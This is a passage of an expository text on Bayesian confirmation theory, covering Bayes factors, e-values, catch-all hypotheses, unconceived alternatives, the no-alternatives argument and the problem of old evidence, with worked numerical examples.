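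### Whether a Bayes factor measures support

Jeffreys divided Bayes factors into grades, from evidence hardly worth mentioning to "decisive" evidence. Many researchers now use a version with rounder cutoffs and different labels. Grossmann lists its grades, with the posterior probability each gives when the prior odds are even.

| Bayes factor | Label | Posterior from even odds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
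| 1 to 3 | Anecdotal | 0.50 to 0.75 | 60 heads in 100, uniform prior (1.1) |
| 3 to 10 | Moderate | 0.75 to 0.91 | 60 heads in 100, prior from 0.5 to 0.7 (4.4) |
| 10 to 30 | Strong | 0.91 to 0.97 | 5,100 heads in 10,000, uniform prior (10.8) |
| 30 to 100 | Very strong | 0.97 to 0.99 | 49 sunrises in a row, uniform prior (50) |
| Over 100 | Extreme | Over 0.99 | 501,000 heads in 1,000,000, uniform prior (108) |

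The labels are easy to misread because few real questions start from even odds. If a claim has prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a Bayes factor of 100, labelled "extreme" evidence, raises its probability to only 0.09. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, doubt that any universal scale for Bayes factors exists. They use the Bayes factor to decide whether the evidence is for or against a hypothesis, and a posterior probability to decide how strong that evidence is.

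Morey and colleagues give a more principled case for the Bayes factor. They define evidence as the impact that data have on a person's evaluation of a theory. If she evaluates theories by giving them probabilities, and updates by conditionalization, then the impact of the data on two rival theories is the factor by which their odds change, which is the Bayes factor. This makes evidence contrastive and extends the likelihoodist's idea to hypotheses with adjustable parameters. But averaging the likelihood over those parameters requires a prior for them, which Royall would not want to accept.

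Lavine and Schervish, in *Bayes Factors*, object that the Bayes factor shares a logical flaw with the p-value. They argue that if one hypothesis implies another, a measure of support should give the second at least as much support as the first. Suppose a coin is either fair, with a prior of 0.98, or two-headed or two-tailed, with priors of 0.01 each, and four tosses all land heads.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Bayes factor against its negation |
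|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | 0.01 | 0.14 | 16.2 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.02 | 0.14 | 8.0 |

"Two-headed" implies "two-headed or two-tailed" but has twice its Bayes factor. The two hypotheses have the same posterior probability, because the four heads rule out a two-tailed coin. *Is the p-value a good measure of evidence?* (2011) notes that posterior odds can never rank a hypothesis above one it implies, since the first can't be more probable than the second.

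Lavine and Schervish conclude that a Bayes factor measures the change in the odds, not the support a hypothesis has afterwards. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that Lindley also preferred to report posterior odds. Others reject the condition itself. Bacchetti (2012), in *Schervish coherence criterion*, argues that data which make one hypothesis more probable and another less probable support the first more, even if the first implies the second. Al-Labadi and colleagues give the example of a person picked at random from a country's whole population. Learning that she favours vaccination may well raise the probability that she is a graduate over 20 by a larger factor than the probability that she is over 20.

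The objection applies Hempel's special consequence condition to degrees of confirmation. Relevance confirmation cannot satisfy that condition, and the Bayes factor is a relevance measure. When the rival of a hypothesis is its negation, the Bayes factor is the measure L. The result is a good reason not to assume that, when two hypotheses overlap, the one with the larger Bayes factor is the better one to believe, but it is not a flaw in the Bayes factor as a measure of change.

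### Error rates and e-values

Bayes factors, like the four main confirmation measures, do not depend on when a researcher planned to stop collecting data. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, counts this against them. She holds that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Someone who runs a 5% significance test after every toss of a fair coin, and stops at the first rejection, is certain to eventually reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Mayo thinks a measure of evidence should reflect this.

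Recent work on e-values answers part of this objection. Statisticians including Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Peter Grünwald developed the theory, in which a researcher tests a hypothesis by betting against it. She stakes $1 on terms that would give her no expected profit if the hypothesis were true, and the e-value is the amount she ends up with. Formally, an e-value is a non-negative quantity calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20, by the same reasoning as Royall's limit on misleading evidence.

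A Bayes factor against a hypothesis with no adjustable parameters is always an e-value, meaning that its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. For example, the Bayes factor for the uniform model against a fair coin is P(k|uniform)/P(k|fair) when k heads come up. If the coin is fair, that result has probability P(k|fair), so the average factor is the sum of P(k|uniform) over all values of k, which is 1. If a researcher bets $1 against the fair coin and her money is multiplied by the Bayes factor, she ends up with 91 cents after 60 heads in 100 tosses. She would need 66 heads to have more than $20, whereas 61 would be enough to reject the fair coin in an ordinary 5% test.

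The guarantee also holds if she can stop whenever she likes. If the coin is fair, the probability that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, however long she continues. But she must choose her prior before the tosses. If she instead always used the value of b that best fit the results, the expected ratio for 100 tosses of a fair coin would be about 13 rather than 1, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

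A Bayes factor may not be an e-value when the hypothesis under test has adjustable parameters. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin's probability of heads, b, is at most 0.5, with a uniform prior over that range, and the rival has a uniform prior from 0.5 to 1. The two models give heads on a single toss probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so the Bayes factor for the rival is 3 after heads and 1/3 after tails. Its expected value is 1 when averaged over the hypothesis's prior, but 1.67 if b is exactly 0.5. An e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 for every b that the hypothesis allows, so this Bayes factor is not an e-value.

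The guarantee also covers only evidence against fairness. The 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses give an e-value of 0.09 against fairness, which means only that the bet against fairness lost money. A Bayesian inverts the ratio and gets a Bayes factor of 10.8 in favour of fairness. But a coin with b = 0.501 would produce a factor above 10 for fairness in most runs of 10,000 tosses, so this "strong" evidence for a fair coin does little to exclude a very slight bias.

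An e-value need not express anyone's beliefs, because a researcher may bet however she likes. This suits people who distrust priors, but using e-values still involves specifying what a rival predicts. If the expected payoff under a fully specified hypothesis is exactly $1, multiplying each outcome's probability by its payoff gives another probability distribution, and the e-value is the likelihood ratio for that distribution against the hypothesis. The bet therefore implies a rival hypothesis, even if the researcher had none in mind.

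### Models that scientists know to be false

Scientists often compare models that nobody thinks are true. Storm researchers, for example, use straight lines to relate a tropical storm's lowest air pressure to its highest wind speed, although they know the real relationship is more complicated. Vassend (2017), in *Foundations of Bayesian Instrumentalism*, asks what a prior for such a line can mean. If a probability is a degree of belief that a hypothesis is true, each line should have a prior probability of 0, which Bayes's theorem could never raise. Yet statisticians give the lines positive priors and often get useful results.

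For example, suppose a coin's real chance of heads is 0.56, and a person compares only the models b = 0.5 and b = 0.6. After 560 heads in 1,000 tosses, the Bayes factor is 50 in favor of b = 0.6. Starting from even odds, that model reaches a posterior probability of 0.98, even though it is false and the observed frequency of 0.56 suggests so.

Some statisticians, including Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, conclude that people should use Bayesian methods only to estimate parameters within a model chosen in some other way, not to choose between models. Vassend replies that they underestimate the problem. Within the straight-line model, every slope belongs to a line that nobody believes in, so priors for slopes are just as puzzling as priors for models. The puzzle does not always arise. Someone who weighs an object can have a degree of belief about its real mass even if she has described the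 instrument's errors only roughly.

Morey and colleagues say that models are neither true nor false, and that a Bayes factor measures evidence within a simplified picture that may not suit the scientific question. Vassend, responding to an earlier version of this view, objects that it does not explain what odds of 5 to 1 for one model over another would mean if neither can be true.

He proposes reading the probability of a hypothesis as a degree of belief that it is the closest to the truth among those under consideration. This works well in the coin example, because 0.6 is closer to 0.56 than 0.5 is. The meaning of "closest" depends on what the model is for, so the right prior partly depends on that too. An engineer who designs buildings to withstand storms cares about the largest error that a line makes anywhere in the range. If she already knows a limit on how fast wind speed can change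 with pressure, she can rule out some steep lines as the best by this standard and give them a prior of 0. Someone who wants a line that is exactly right at one or more points has reason to favour steep lines, because they are more likely to cross the true curve.

Bayes's theorem now requires the probability of the data given that a certain line is the closest to the truth, but the line itself gives only the probability the data would have if it were true. These can be very different. Jan Sprenger avoids the mismatch by treating the probabilities as conditional on a supposition that everyone knows to be false, that one of the models is true. The likelihoods then have their usual meaning. But Vassend points out that it is not easy to say what someone should believe about wind speeds on the supposition that they follow a straight line exactly. He argues that, on plausible assumptions, the two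 readings of the probabilities can be translated into each other, because the natural way to evaluate such a supposition is to ask which possibilities are most similar to the actual world.

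## When the true hypothesis may be missing from the list

The doctor has assumed so far that her patient has H1, H2 or H3. If the patient has a fourth condition that the doctor has never heard of, the doctor is certain of something false. Further tests can't correct her, because conditionalization never raises a probability of 0. The standard remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true, so that the list is a partition whatever the patient has.

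Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior of 0.5 and halves the other priors. To use Bayes's theorem she also needs the probability of a positive test in a patient who has none of the three conditions. Her posteriors vary greatly with that number:

| Likelihood of the catch-all | P(E) | H1 (prior 0.05) | H2 (prior 0.25) | H3 (prior 0.20) | Catch-all (prior 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0 |
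| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

If the catch-all has a likelihood of 1, the positive test lowers the probability of H2 from 0.25 to 0.21, and so disconfirms the diagnosis it seemed to support. But H2 is still 3.75 times as probable as H1 in every row, as it was without the catch-all, because the catch-all does not appear in the odds form of Bayes's theorem and halving both priors does not change their ratio.

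An unknown catch-all therefore doesn't affect the odds between listed rivals, but it can change how probable each rival is, whether the evidence confirms it, and which rival the evidence confirms more. Without the catch-all, H2 scored higher than H1 on the measures D, L and Z. In the last row, the test slightly confirms H1 and disconfirms H2, so H1 scores higher on all three. Only R ranks the two diagnoses the same way throughout.

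### Why nobody knows the catch-all's likelihood

A hospital could estimate the missing number by checking how often the test was positive in patients who turned out to have something else. Physicists have no such records for fundamental theories. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, uses the example of nineteenth-century optics, where the listed theories were that light consists of particles and that it consists of waves. The catch-all, that both are false, amounts to saying that some other possible theory is true, perhaps one that physicists had dismissed or one that nobody had yet invented. Like the likelihood of any negation, its likelihood is an average of the likelihoods of these theories, weighted by their priors. Some of them will entail the evidence and so have a likelihood of 1, but the average also depends on the others and on all the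 weights. Salmon concludes that estimating it means trying to guess the future history of science.

Duhem already raised this worry when he asked whether light, if it was not a swarm of projectiles, had to be a wave or could be something else. In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician George Barnard told Savage that probabilities add up to 1 only if someone has counted every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. The measure L and the weak law of likelihood have the same problem, since both use the likelihood of a hypothesis's negation.

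### Theories that nobody had thought of

The catch-all matters little if its probability is tiny. Many philosophers of science think the mere possibility of an unknown rival is no reason to doubt a successful theory. Philip Kitcher, for example, asks doubters to produce the rival so that scientists can judge whether it is serious.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford agrees about bare possibilities but thinks that history gives a stronger reason to suspect missing rivals. He first made the argument in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), developed it in the book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), and summarizes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's, and Newton's to the mechanics of today. Each time, the evidence available under the earlier theory also strongly supported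 the later one, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have serious, unconceived rivals that fit the present evidence equally well. In Bayesian terms, he is arguing that the catch-all deserves a substantial probability.

Stanford's detailed cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin thought features of the parents' bodies directly caused similar features in their offspring, and did not consider that the same hereditary material might have shaped both. Francis Galton overlooked the possibility that the effect of one hereditary unit depends on the others. August Weismann never conceived of a process that would leave a complete copy of the hereditary information in every specialized cell. Later biologists accepted all these ideas, so Stanford can call them serious possibilities rather than far-fetched ones like Descartes's deceiving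 demon.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that these are failures of individuals. The cases span about 25 years, early in the search for the biological basis of heredity, when few people worked on it. Other scientists soon thought of the missing ideas. With more people and more time, science as a whole might eventually think of all the serious possibilities. Stanford answered that the space of possible theories seems to have no definite boundary, so a longer search gives little assurance that nothing is missing.

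In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) objects that the historical cases don't support this answer. Scientists who are bad at noticing rival theories may now have none left to notice, just as people who are bad at noticing tigers may live where there are none. The sample is also biased, because it contains only theories that scientists have since discarded. If a discarded theory usually gives way to a new idea, and seldom to one that scientists had already considered and rejected, we should expect cases like Stanford's whether or not today's theories have unknown rivals. By the law of likelihood, such cases would then favour neither view.

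A defender could say that some past theories are still accepted, and that Stanford might have picked those. Ruhmkorff replies that the argument would then depend on how many past theories turned out false, making it the same as the older "pessimistic induction". This reply seems right about the existence of unknown rivals. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, still thinks Stanford adds something to the older argument, because the failure to conceive of alternatives helps explain why past science went wrong.

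Other critics accept that unknown rivals exist but argue that they matter little, because later theories often keep important parts of earlier ones. Stanford replies that this offers little reassurance unless someone can say in advance which parts of a current theory will last.

### Comparing only the listed theories

Salmon proposes comparing theories with each other instead of asking how probable each one is. He follows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists always choose between theories and never abandon one until a rival is available. The odds form is enough for this choice, and it does not need the catch-all. A scientist should switch to a rival exactly when the likelihood ratio in its favour exceeds the prior odds against it, which is why the doctor would need six independent positives to switch from H2 to H1. Unlike a likelihoodist, Salmon keeps the priors,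 which he reads as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed.

Listed theories can have unclear likelihoods too. If the earth circles the sun, the stars should seem to shift during the year, yet sixteenth-century astronomers saw no shift. Copernicus's theory could accommodate this if the stars were extremely far away. Adding that assumption raises the likelihood of "no visible shift" to 1, but the enlarged theory has a lower prior because the assumption looked implausible at the time. Salmon calls such additions "plausible scenarios". Once they are added, the dispute is about the priors instead of the likelihoods.

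Salmon judges that until Newton the best available theory was Tycho Brahe's, in which the sun circles a stationary earth and the other planets circle the sun. That theory was false, so the example also shows a weakness of Salmon's method, which ranks theories by their present merits but doesn't give the probability that the best one is true. Mayo, in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, argues more generally that Bayesians who retell such episodes reconstruct the problem of theory choice without solving it. This complaint has some force here, because scientists had to judge for themselves how plausible very distant stars were. Vassend doubts that an ideal agent with probabilities for every conceivable theory is a realistic model of science, and uses Bayesian methods only to give provisional scores to a particular set of hypotheses.

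### Keeping some probability in reserve

Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, named the catch-all and wanted scientists to take it seriously. His "tempering condition" requires them to give any seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough that it could win. Salmon reports that Shimony also recommended fairly low priors for the stated theories and a fairly high one for the catch-all, since experience shows that science is hard.

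The philosopher Paul Teller objected that "seriously proposed" was vague, and that only experience could show whether such hypotheses are more often close to the truth than others. Shimony, in *Vindication*, conceded that experience has to help. He suggested counting a proposal as serious if it arises in circumstances that have produced good guesses before. He still thought some of the justification had to be practical, because a person who gives serious proposals no preference gives up on systematic knowledge and gains nothing in return.

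Reserving credence for a catch-all protects against overconfidence, but it makes high probabilities hard to justify. With half her credence on the catch-all, the doctor can be sure only that the probability of H2 is at least 0.21 after one positive test, since the catch-all might have predicted the result with certainty. This minimum falls to 0.14 after two positives and 0.04 after five. More data can therefore lower the minimum, unless she assumes something about how well unknown conditions would predict the data.

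### When a new theory joins the list

The probability reserved for the catch-all also supplies a prior for each new theory. The philosopher John Earman says that scientists "shave off" a new theory from the catch-all and leave the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors discovering a disease, after which the catch-all shrinks to "one of the remaining unknown diseases".

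Earman was dissatisfied with this rule of "shaving off" probability for each new hypothesis from a reserve. If the reserve starts at 0.5 and each new hypothesis gets half of what is left, the first gets 0.25 and the tenth only about 0.0005, though the tenth may be just as good. He also thought that shaving off does not describe scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically different from earlier ones.

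In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) avoid the shrinking reserve by never assigning it a number, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In its "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in every formula as unknown quantities, which cancel when a person compares two listed hypotheses. In the "silent" version, all probabilities are conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal version when someone proposes a new hypothesis. The person then chooses a prior for the new hypothesis as if it had been on the list from the start, and scales down the probabilities of the old ones so that the ratios between them stay the same.

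Suppose the doctor sees the positive result and then reads about a fourth condition, H4, which produces a positive test in 90% of patients who have it. She decides that H4 should have had a prior of 0.2.

| Diagnosis | Posterior before she hears of H4 | Revised prior | Likelihood of E | Revised posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| H2 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| H3 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
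| H4 | not listed | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

H2 falls from 0.71 to 0.47 although the doctor has done no new test. Ordinary conditionalization has no way to represent this change. (Whether evidence that she already had can count in favour of H4 is a puzzle in its own right.)

The drawback is that every probability in the table depends on a supposition the doctor may not believe. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this, and say that their framework offers norms for conditional belief only. The framework also gives no rule for how large the new hypothesis's prior should be, which strongly affects the results in the example.

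Keeping the old ratios fixed is also sometimes questionable. If H4 were a newly discovered relative of H3, and the discovery showed that this family of diseases was more common than doctors had thought, H3 should become more probable relative to H1 and H2. To represent that change, the doctor has to treat the discovery as evidence as well as add H4 to the list.

If a Bayesian starts with the true hypothesis on her list, her predictions are guaranteed to match that hypothesis's predictions in the long run. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses this guarantee, even if the true hypothesis is eventually added to the list. The guarantee can fail when false hypotheses, each tailored to the data so far, keep being added. A modified version of the proposal restores a form of the guarantee by limiting how much a new hypothesis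 can gain from old data.

### Failure to find a rival as evidence

Scientists sometimes argue that a theory is probably right because nobody has found a satisfactory alternative. Dawid has used this argument to explain why many physicists trust string theory without direct experimental tests. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) analyse the reasoning in Bayesian terms in *The No Alternatives Argument*. The evidence F is that scientists have looked for an alternative to the theory H and failed to find one. H does not predict F, so F can't support H in the usual way. F instead bears on H through a third quantity, the unknown number of satisfactory alternatives.

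Their proof that F confirms H makes these assumptions:

- The number of alternatives is the only link between F and H. Once that number is fixed, F makes no difference to the probability of H.
- The more alternatives there are, the less probable it is that scientists fail to find one.
- The more alternatives there are, the less probable it is that H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all the relevant data, including data still to come.
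- The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the scientific problem is.
- The person is uncertain about the number, and the two declines above are real declines somewhere in the range that she thinks possible.

Suppose a scientist assigns a probability of 0.2 to H having few alternatives and 0.8 to it having many. The probability that H is adequate is 0.8 if there are few and 0.1 if there are many, so her prior for H is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.24. She then searches for alternatives. If the probability of finding none is 0.8 when there are few and 0.4 when there are many, a failed search raises the probability that there are few from 0.2 to 1/3, and the probability of H from 0.24 to 0.33.

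How much a failed search for alternatives raises the probability of H depends on how hard the problem is. If the search would probably fail anyway, say with probability 0.95 when there are few alternatives and 0.90 when there are many, the probability of H rises only from 0.24 to about 0.25. Stanford's history is relevant here, even if Ruhmkorff is right about its limits, because Darwin, Galton and Weismann all missed alternatives that existed. A failure to find an alternative may therefore be almost as probable when there are many as when there are few.

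Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, questions the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and proves a more general theorem. Tushar Menon, in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), argues that F gives significant support only if someone tunes the prior for the number of alternatives implausibly. In the example above, F raises the probability of H only from 0.107 to 0.114 for someone who gives "few" a probability of 0.01. Dawid replies, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a research field that has already had successes.

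van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, who think that only data about a theory's subject matter can confirm it. On this view, the proof can convince only people who already accept that other kinds of fact can confirm a theory. The objection holds for an empiricist who refuses to assign a probability to the number of alternatives, or who is sure that there are always infinitely many. Someone who is unsure of the number must accept the proof's conclusion, but may find that the support is very small.

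### When a comparison is not enough

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the safety rules and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so the evidence favours "careless" by about three million to one. But five positives are also very improbable for a careless kitchen, where the most likely result, a single infected dish, has a probability of 0.41. She then thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If the contamination hypothesis and "careless" had equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable.

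The first comparison was correct, but an inspector who closed the restaurant because of it would have made a mistake. Low likelihoods alone would not have warned her, since any long and detailed record is improbable on every hypothesis. The warning sign was that both hypotheses had made some other result much more probable than the one she got. Salmon finds a similar sign in optics. The Scottish physicist David Brewster had discovered dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases, and neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could explain them. With hindsight, Salmon says, the catch-all "was looking very strong". A scientist who only compared the two theories would have had no reason to look for a third. (If all the listed hypotheses are models that scientists know to be false, the catch-all is certain from the start, and a comparison can at most show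 which model serves best.)

Decisions also often need more than a comparison. Suppose that the treatment for H2 is risky and worth giving only if H2 is more probable than not. The odds of 15 to 4 for H2 over H1 are the same whether the probability of H2 is 0.71 or 0.21, so the doctor can't use them alone to decide whether to treat. But she doesn't need an exact probability for the catch-all, or any likelihood for it. Suppose she scales down her original priors to make room for the catch-all. The probability of H2 then stays above one half after the positive test as long as the catch-all's prior is below 0.15, even if every unknown condition would have produced a positive result. Hospital records of patients who turned out to have something else might well justify that limit.

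## Counting evidence that was already known

The doctor had already seen the positive test when she read about the fourth condition, H4, so she worked out the test's effect on H4 as if H4 had been on her list from the start. Strictly, conditionalization does not allow this, because she was certain of the result before she thought of H4, and learning something she is already certain of changes none of her credences. *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour 1980) bases an objection to Bayesian confirmation theory on this problem, because scientists often support new theories with facts that were already known. Copernicus relied on observations made over thousands of years, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from two of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which predated Newton's book.

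### Mercury's orbit

Einstein's use of the orbit of Mercury is the best-known case. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, slowly moves round the sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found an unexplained remainder of 38 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb calculated a substantially higher figure around 1890, and in 1912 Eric Doolittle used a different method and came within about two seconds of Newcomb's figure. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity implies an extra 43 seconds per century, which agreed with the astronomers. Other physicists found this very persuasive, and Glymour conjectures that without it the British would not have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919.

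Let H be general relativity, and let E be the statement that Mercury's perihelion moves about 43 seconds per century more than the other planets can explain. Glymour's argument is then short:

1. By 1915 physicists were certain of E, so P(E) = 1.
2. If E is certain, it is also certain on the supposition that H is true, so P(E|H) = 1.
3. Bayes's theorem gives P(H|E) = P(H) × 1/1 = P(H).
4. Evidence confirms a hypothesis only if it raises its probability, so E does not confirm H.

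Allowing a small doubt about E hardly helps. If P(E) is 0.99 and H entails E, learning E raises the probability of H only from 0.1 to 0.101, because a successful prediction strongly supports a hypothesis only if it was improbable beforehand. Glymour also rejects the reply that an ideal Bayesian would have thought of every theory in advance, because Bayesians want to explain how good scientists reason, and good scientists come across new theories.

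David Christensen's measure of confirmation, P(H|E) − P(H|not-E), works better when the evidence is nearly certain. If the doctor is 99% sure that the test was positive, this measure still gives H2 a score of 0.37, the same as before the test, while the difference measure, D, falls to 0.004. But Christensen's measure is undefined once she is fully certain, because calculating P(H|not-E) then requires dividing by zero.

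### Whether it raised confidence and whether it still supports

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separates two questions that Glymour treats as one. The historical question is how thinking about Mercury could have made Einstein more confident of his theory in 1915, when he already knew about the anomaly. The present-day question is why Mercury still counts as evidence for general relativity when thinking about it no longer makes any physicist more confident.

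The question of whether known evidence supports a hypothesis also arises for evidence that was new when it arrived. The positive test raised the doctor's credence in H2 from 0.5 to 0.71. The next day, P(E) is 1 and both P(H2) and P(H2|E) are 0.71, so by the relevance definition the test no longer confirms H2, although it is still her main reason for believing it. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells calls this the problem of old new evidence. In the same way, Glymour's argument would remove the support that the 1919 eclipse gave to general relativity.

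### The credence one would have had without the evidence

The obvious answer to the standing question is to use the credences a person would have if she did not know E. The philosopher Colin Howson calculates P(H|E) and P(H) from background knowledge with E removed, and treats the difference as the support that E gives H. This is easy for the doctor, who can go back to her credences just before the test, when P(E) was 0.42. Glymour agrees that the method works in similar cases, such as a coin that someone has just tossed three times.

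He doubts that it works for Mercury, because no single event made the anomaly certain. Le Verrier and Newcomb had both approximated an infinite series by its first terms without proving that the series converged, so the whole anomaly could have been a mathematical error until Doolittle avoided that assumption. Confidence in E grew over half a century, so there is no obvious date to go back to. The choice of date can matter a great deal. Suppose astronomers had measured the bending of starlight by the sun around 1900. A later physicist judging how strongly this supported general relativity might imagine himself in the nineteenth century. But he might then have expected starlight to bend anyway, since Johann von Soldner had derived a deflection from Newton's principles in 1801.

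Removing E also affects other credences. Someone who is certain of E is also certain of "E or Q" for any statement Q, so she needs a new credence in each of these once E is removed. She may also know the results of experiments that nobody would have done if E had been unknown.

Calculating P(E) from the theories available at the time might avoid this, but the new theory has to be included. Suppose the older theories together have a credence of 0.8 and give E a probability of 0.05, and a new theory with a credence of 0.2 entails E. Averaging over the older theories alone gives P(E) = 0.04, and Bayes's theorem then gives the new theory an impossible probability of 0.2/0.04 = 5. Including the new theory raises P(E) to 0.24 and gives a sensible posterior of 0.83. But Glymour points out that this is coherent only if the listed theories are the only possible ones, and usually nobody knows what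 probability a catch-all hypothesis would give to E.

These objections show that the credence without E is often vague, but not that it is useless. Most physicists in 1915 could have said that an unexplained 43 seconds was improbable on Newton's theory without deciding which year they were imagining. The more serious limitation, as Garber points out, is that the method doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose. It only describes a rise that would have happened in other circumstances.

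### Learning what a theory entails

Garber thinks Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it entailed the anomaly. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this discovery, because coherence requires certainty about every logical truth. An ideal Bayesian would know everything a theory entails as soon as she thought of the theory, so her first credence in it would already take the old evidence into account. Einstein, however, had to do a new calculation to find out what the final version of his theory implied, since an earlier version had given him only 18 seconds in 1913.

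Garber therefore treats Bayesian theory as a tool for particular problems, more like a pocket calculator than a robot scientist. For each problem, a person lists only the statements that concern her, and one of these can be "H entails E". The calculator treats this as a simple statement that might be true or false, so she can give it a credence between 0 and 1 and later conditionalize on it. Garber adds the requirement that anyone who is certain of H and of "H entails E" must also be certain of E. He proves that a person can meet these conditions, be certain of E throughout, and still become more confident of H when she learns that H entails E. This is his example:

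| | H entails E | H does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Her credence in H begins at 0.4. When she learns that H entails E, only the first column is left, and her credence rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The proof shows that such a rise is possible, but not that it is reasonable. Suppose we swap the 0.3 with the 0.1 to its right and change the second row to 0.3 and 0.3. All of Garber's conditions still hold, but the same discovery now lowers her credence in H from 0.4 to 0.25. Richard Jeffrey and John Earman looked for further conditions that would guarantee a rise, but Jeffrey's require the theory to have a prior of at most 1/2.

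Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed simpler conditions in 2015. They replaced "H entails E" with "H adequately explains E" and also considered whether H's best competitor explains E. Suppose a physicist's credence in H would be 0.6 if only H explained E, 0.3 if both theories did, 0.2 if neither did and 0.1 if only the competitor did. If she thinks these four cases equally probable, her credence in H is 0.3. Learning that H explains E leaves only the first two cases and raises her credence to 0.45. Learning this always raises the credence in H if H is more probable in each case where it explains E than in each case where it does not. The result still holds if H is equally probable when both theories explain E and when neither does.

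This is more plausible than Jeffrey's requirement, and it covers theories that make the evidence only probable. Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that solutions of this more general kind are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. The conditions also come close to assuming the result, because someone who wonders why explaining a known fact should make a theory more credible will also wonder why the credences should be 0.6 and 0.2. Eva and Hartmann (2019) give a slightly deeper reason in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, arguing that a theory gains credibility when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we know.

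Glymour knew of Garber's idea before either of them published, and he accepted that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters. But he denied that the connection is simply entailment, for the same reasons that hypothetico-deductivism fails, and he thought that an account of the connection would be much more interesting than the resulting change in credence. He seems right about what scientists argue over, but this does not refute Garber's account of how learning of the connection changes credences.

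Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, combines Garber's idea with credences that leave E out. He imagines a scientist who does not know E, and reads P(E|H) as the probability E would have on the supposition that H is true. Suppose this scientist gives H a prior of 0.2 and thinks there is an even chance, whether or not H is true, that H accounts for E. If H is true and accounts for E, E is certain, and otherwise it has a probability of 0.2. Then P(H|E) is 0.43, and it rises to 0.56 if she also learns that H accounts for E. Sprenger proves that there is always a rise under three assumptions, which this example satisfies:

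- If H is true and accounts for E, E is certain (or, in a more general version, nearly certain).
- If H is false, whether it would account for E makes no difference to the probability of E.
- The discovery that H accounts for E does not in itself count too heavily against H.

Critics object that Einstein already knew E when his confidence rose, whereas for Sprenger's imagined scientist E is not old evidence. This objection is much weaker if the real scientist has the credences that the imagined one would have after learning E. Her credence in H is then 0.43, and the discovery raises it to 0.56, as Garber wanted. But a real scientist who never went through these steps may have quite different credences. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a simple solution. He is probably right about the standing question,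 but answering the historical question seems to require some account of logical discovery, because Einstein learned only a logical fact.

### Comparing the rival theories

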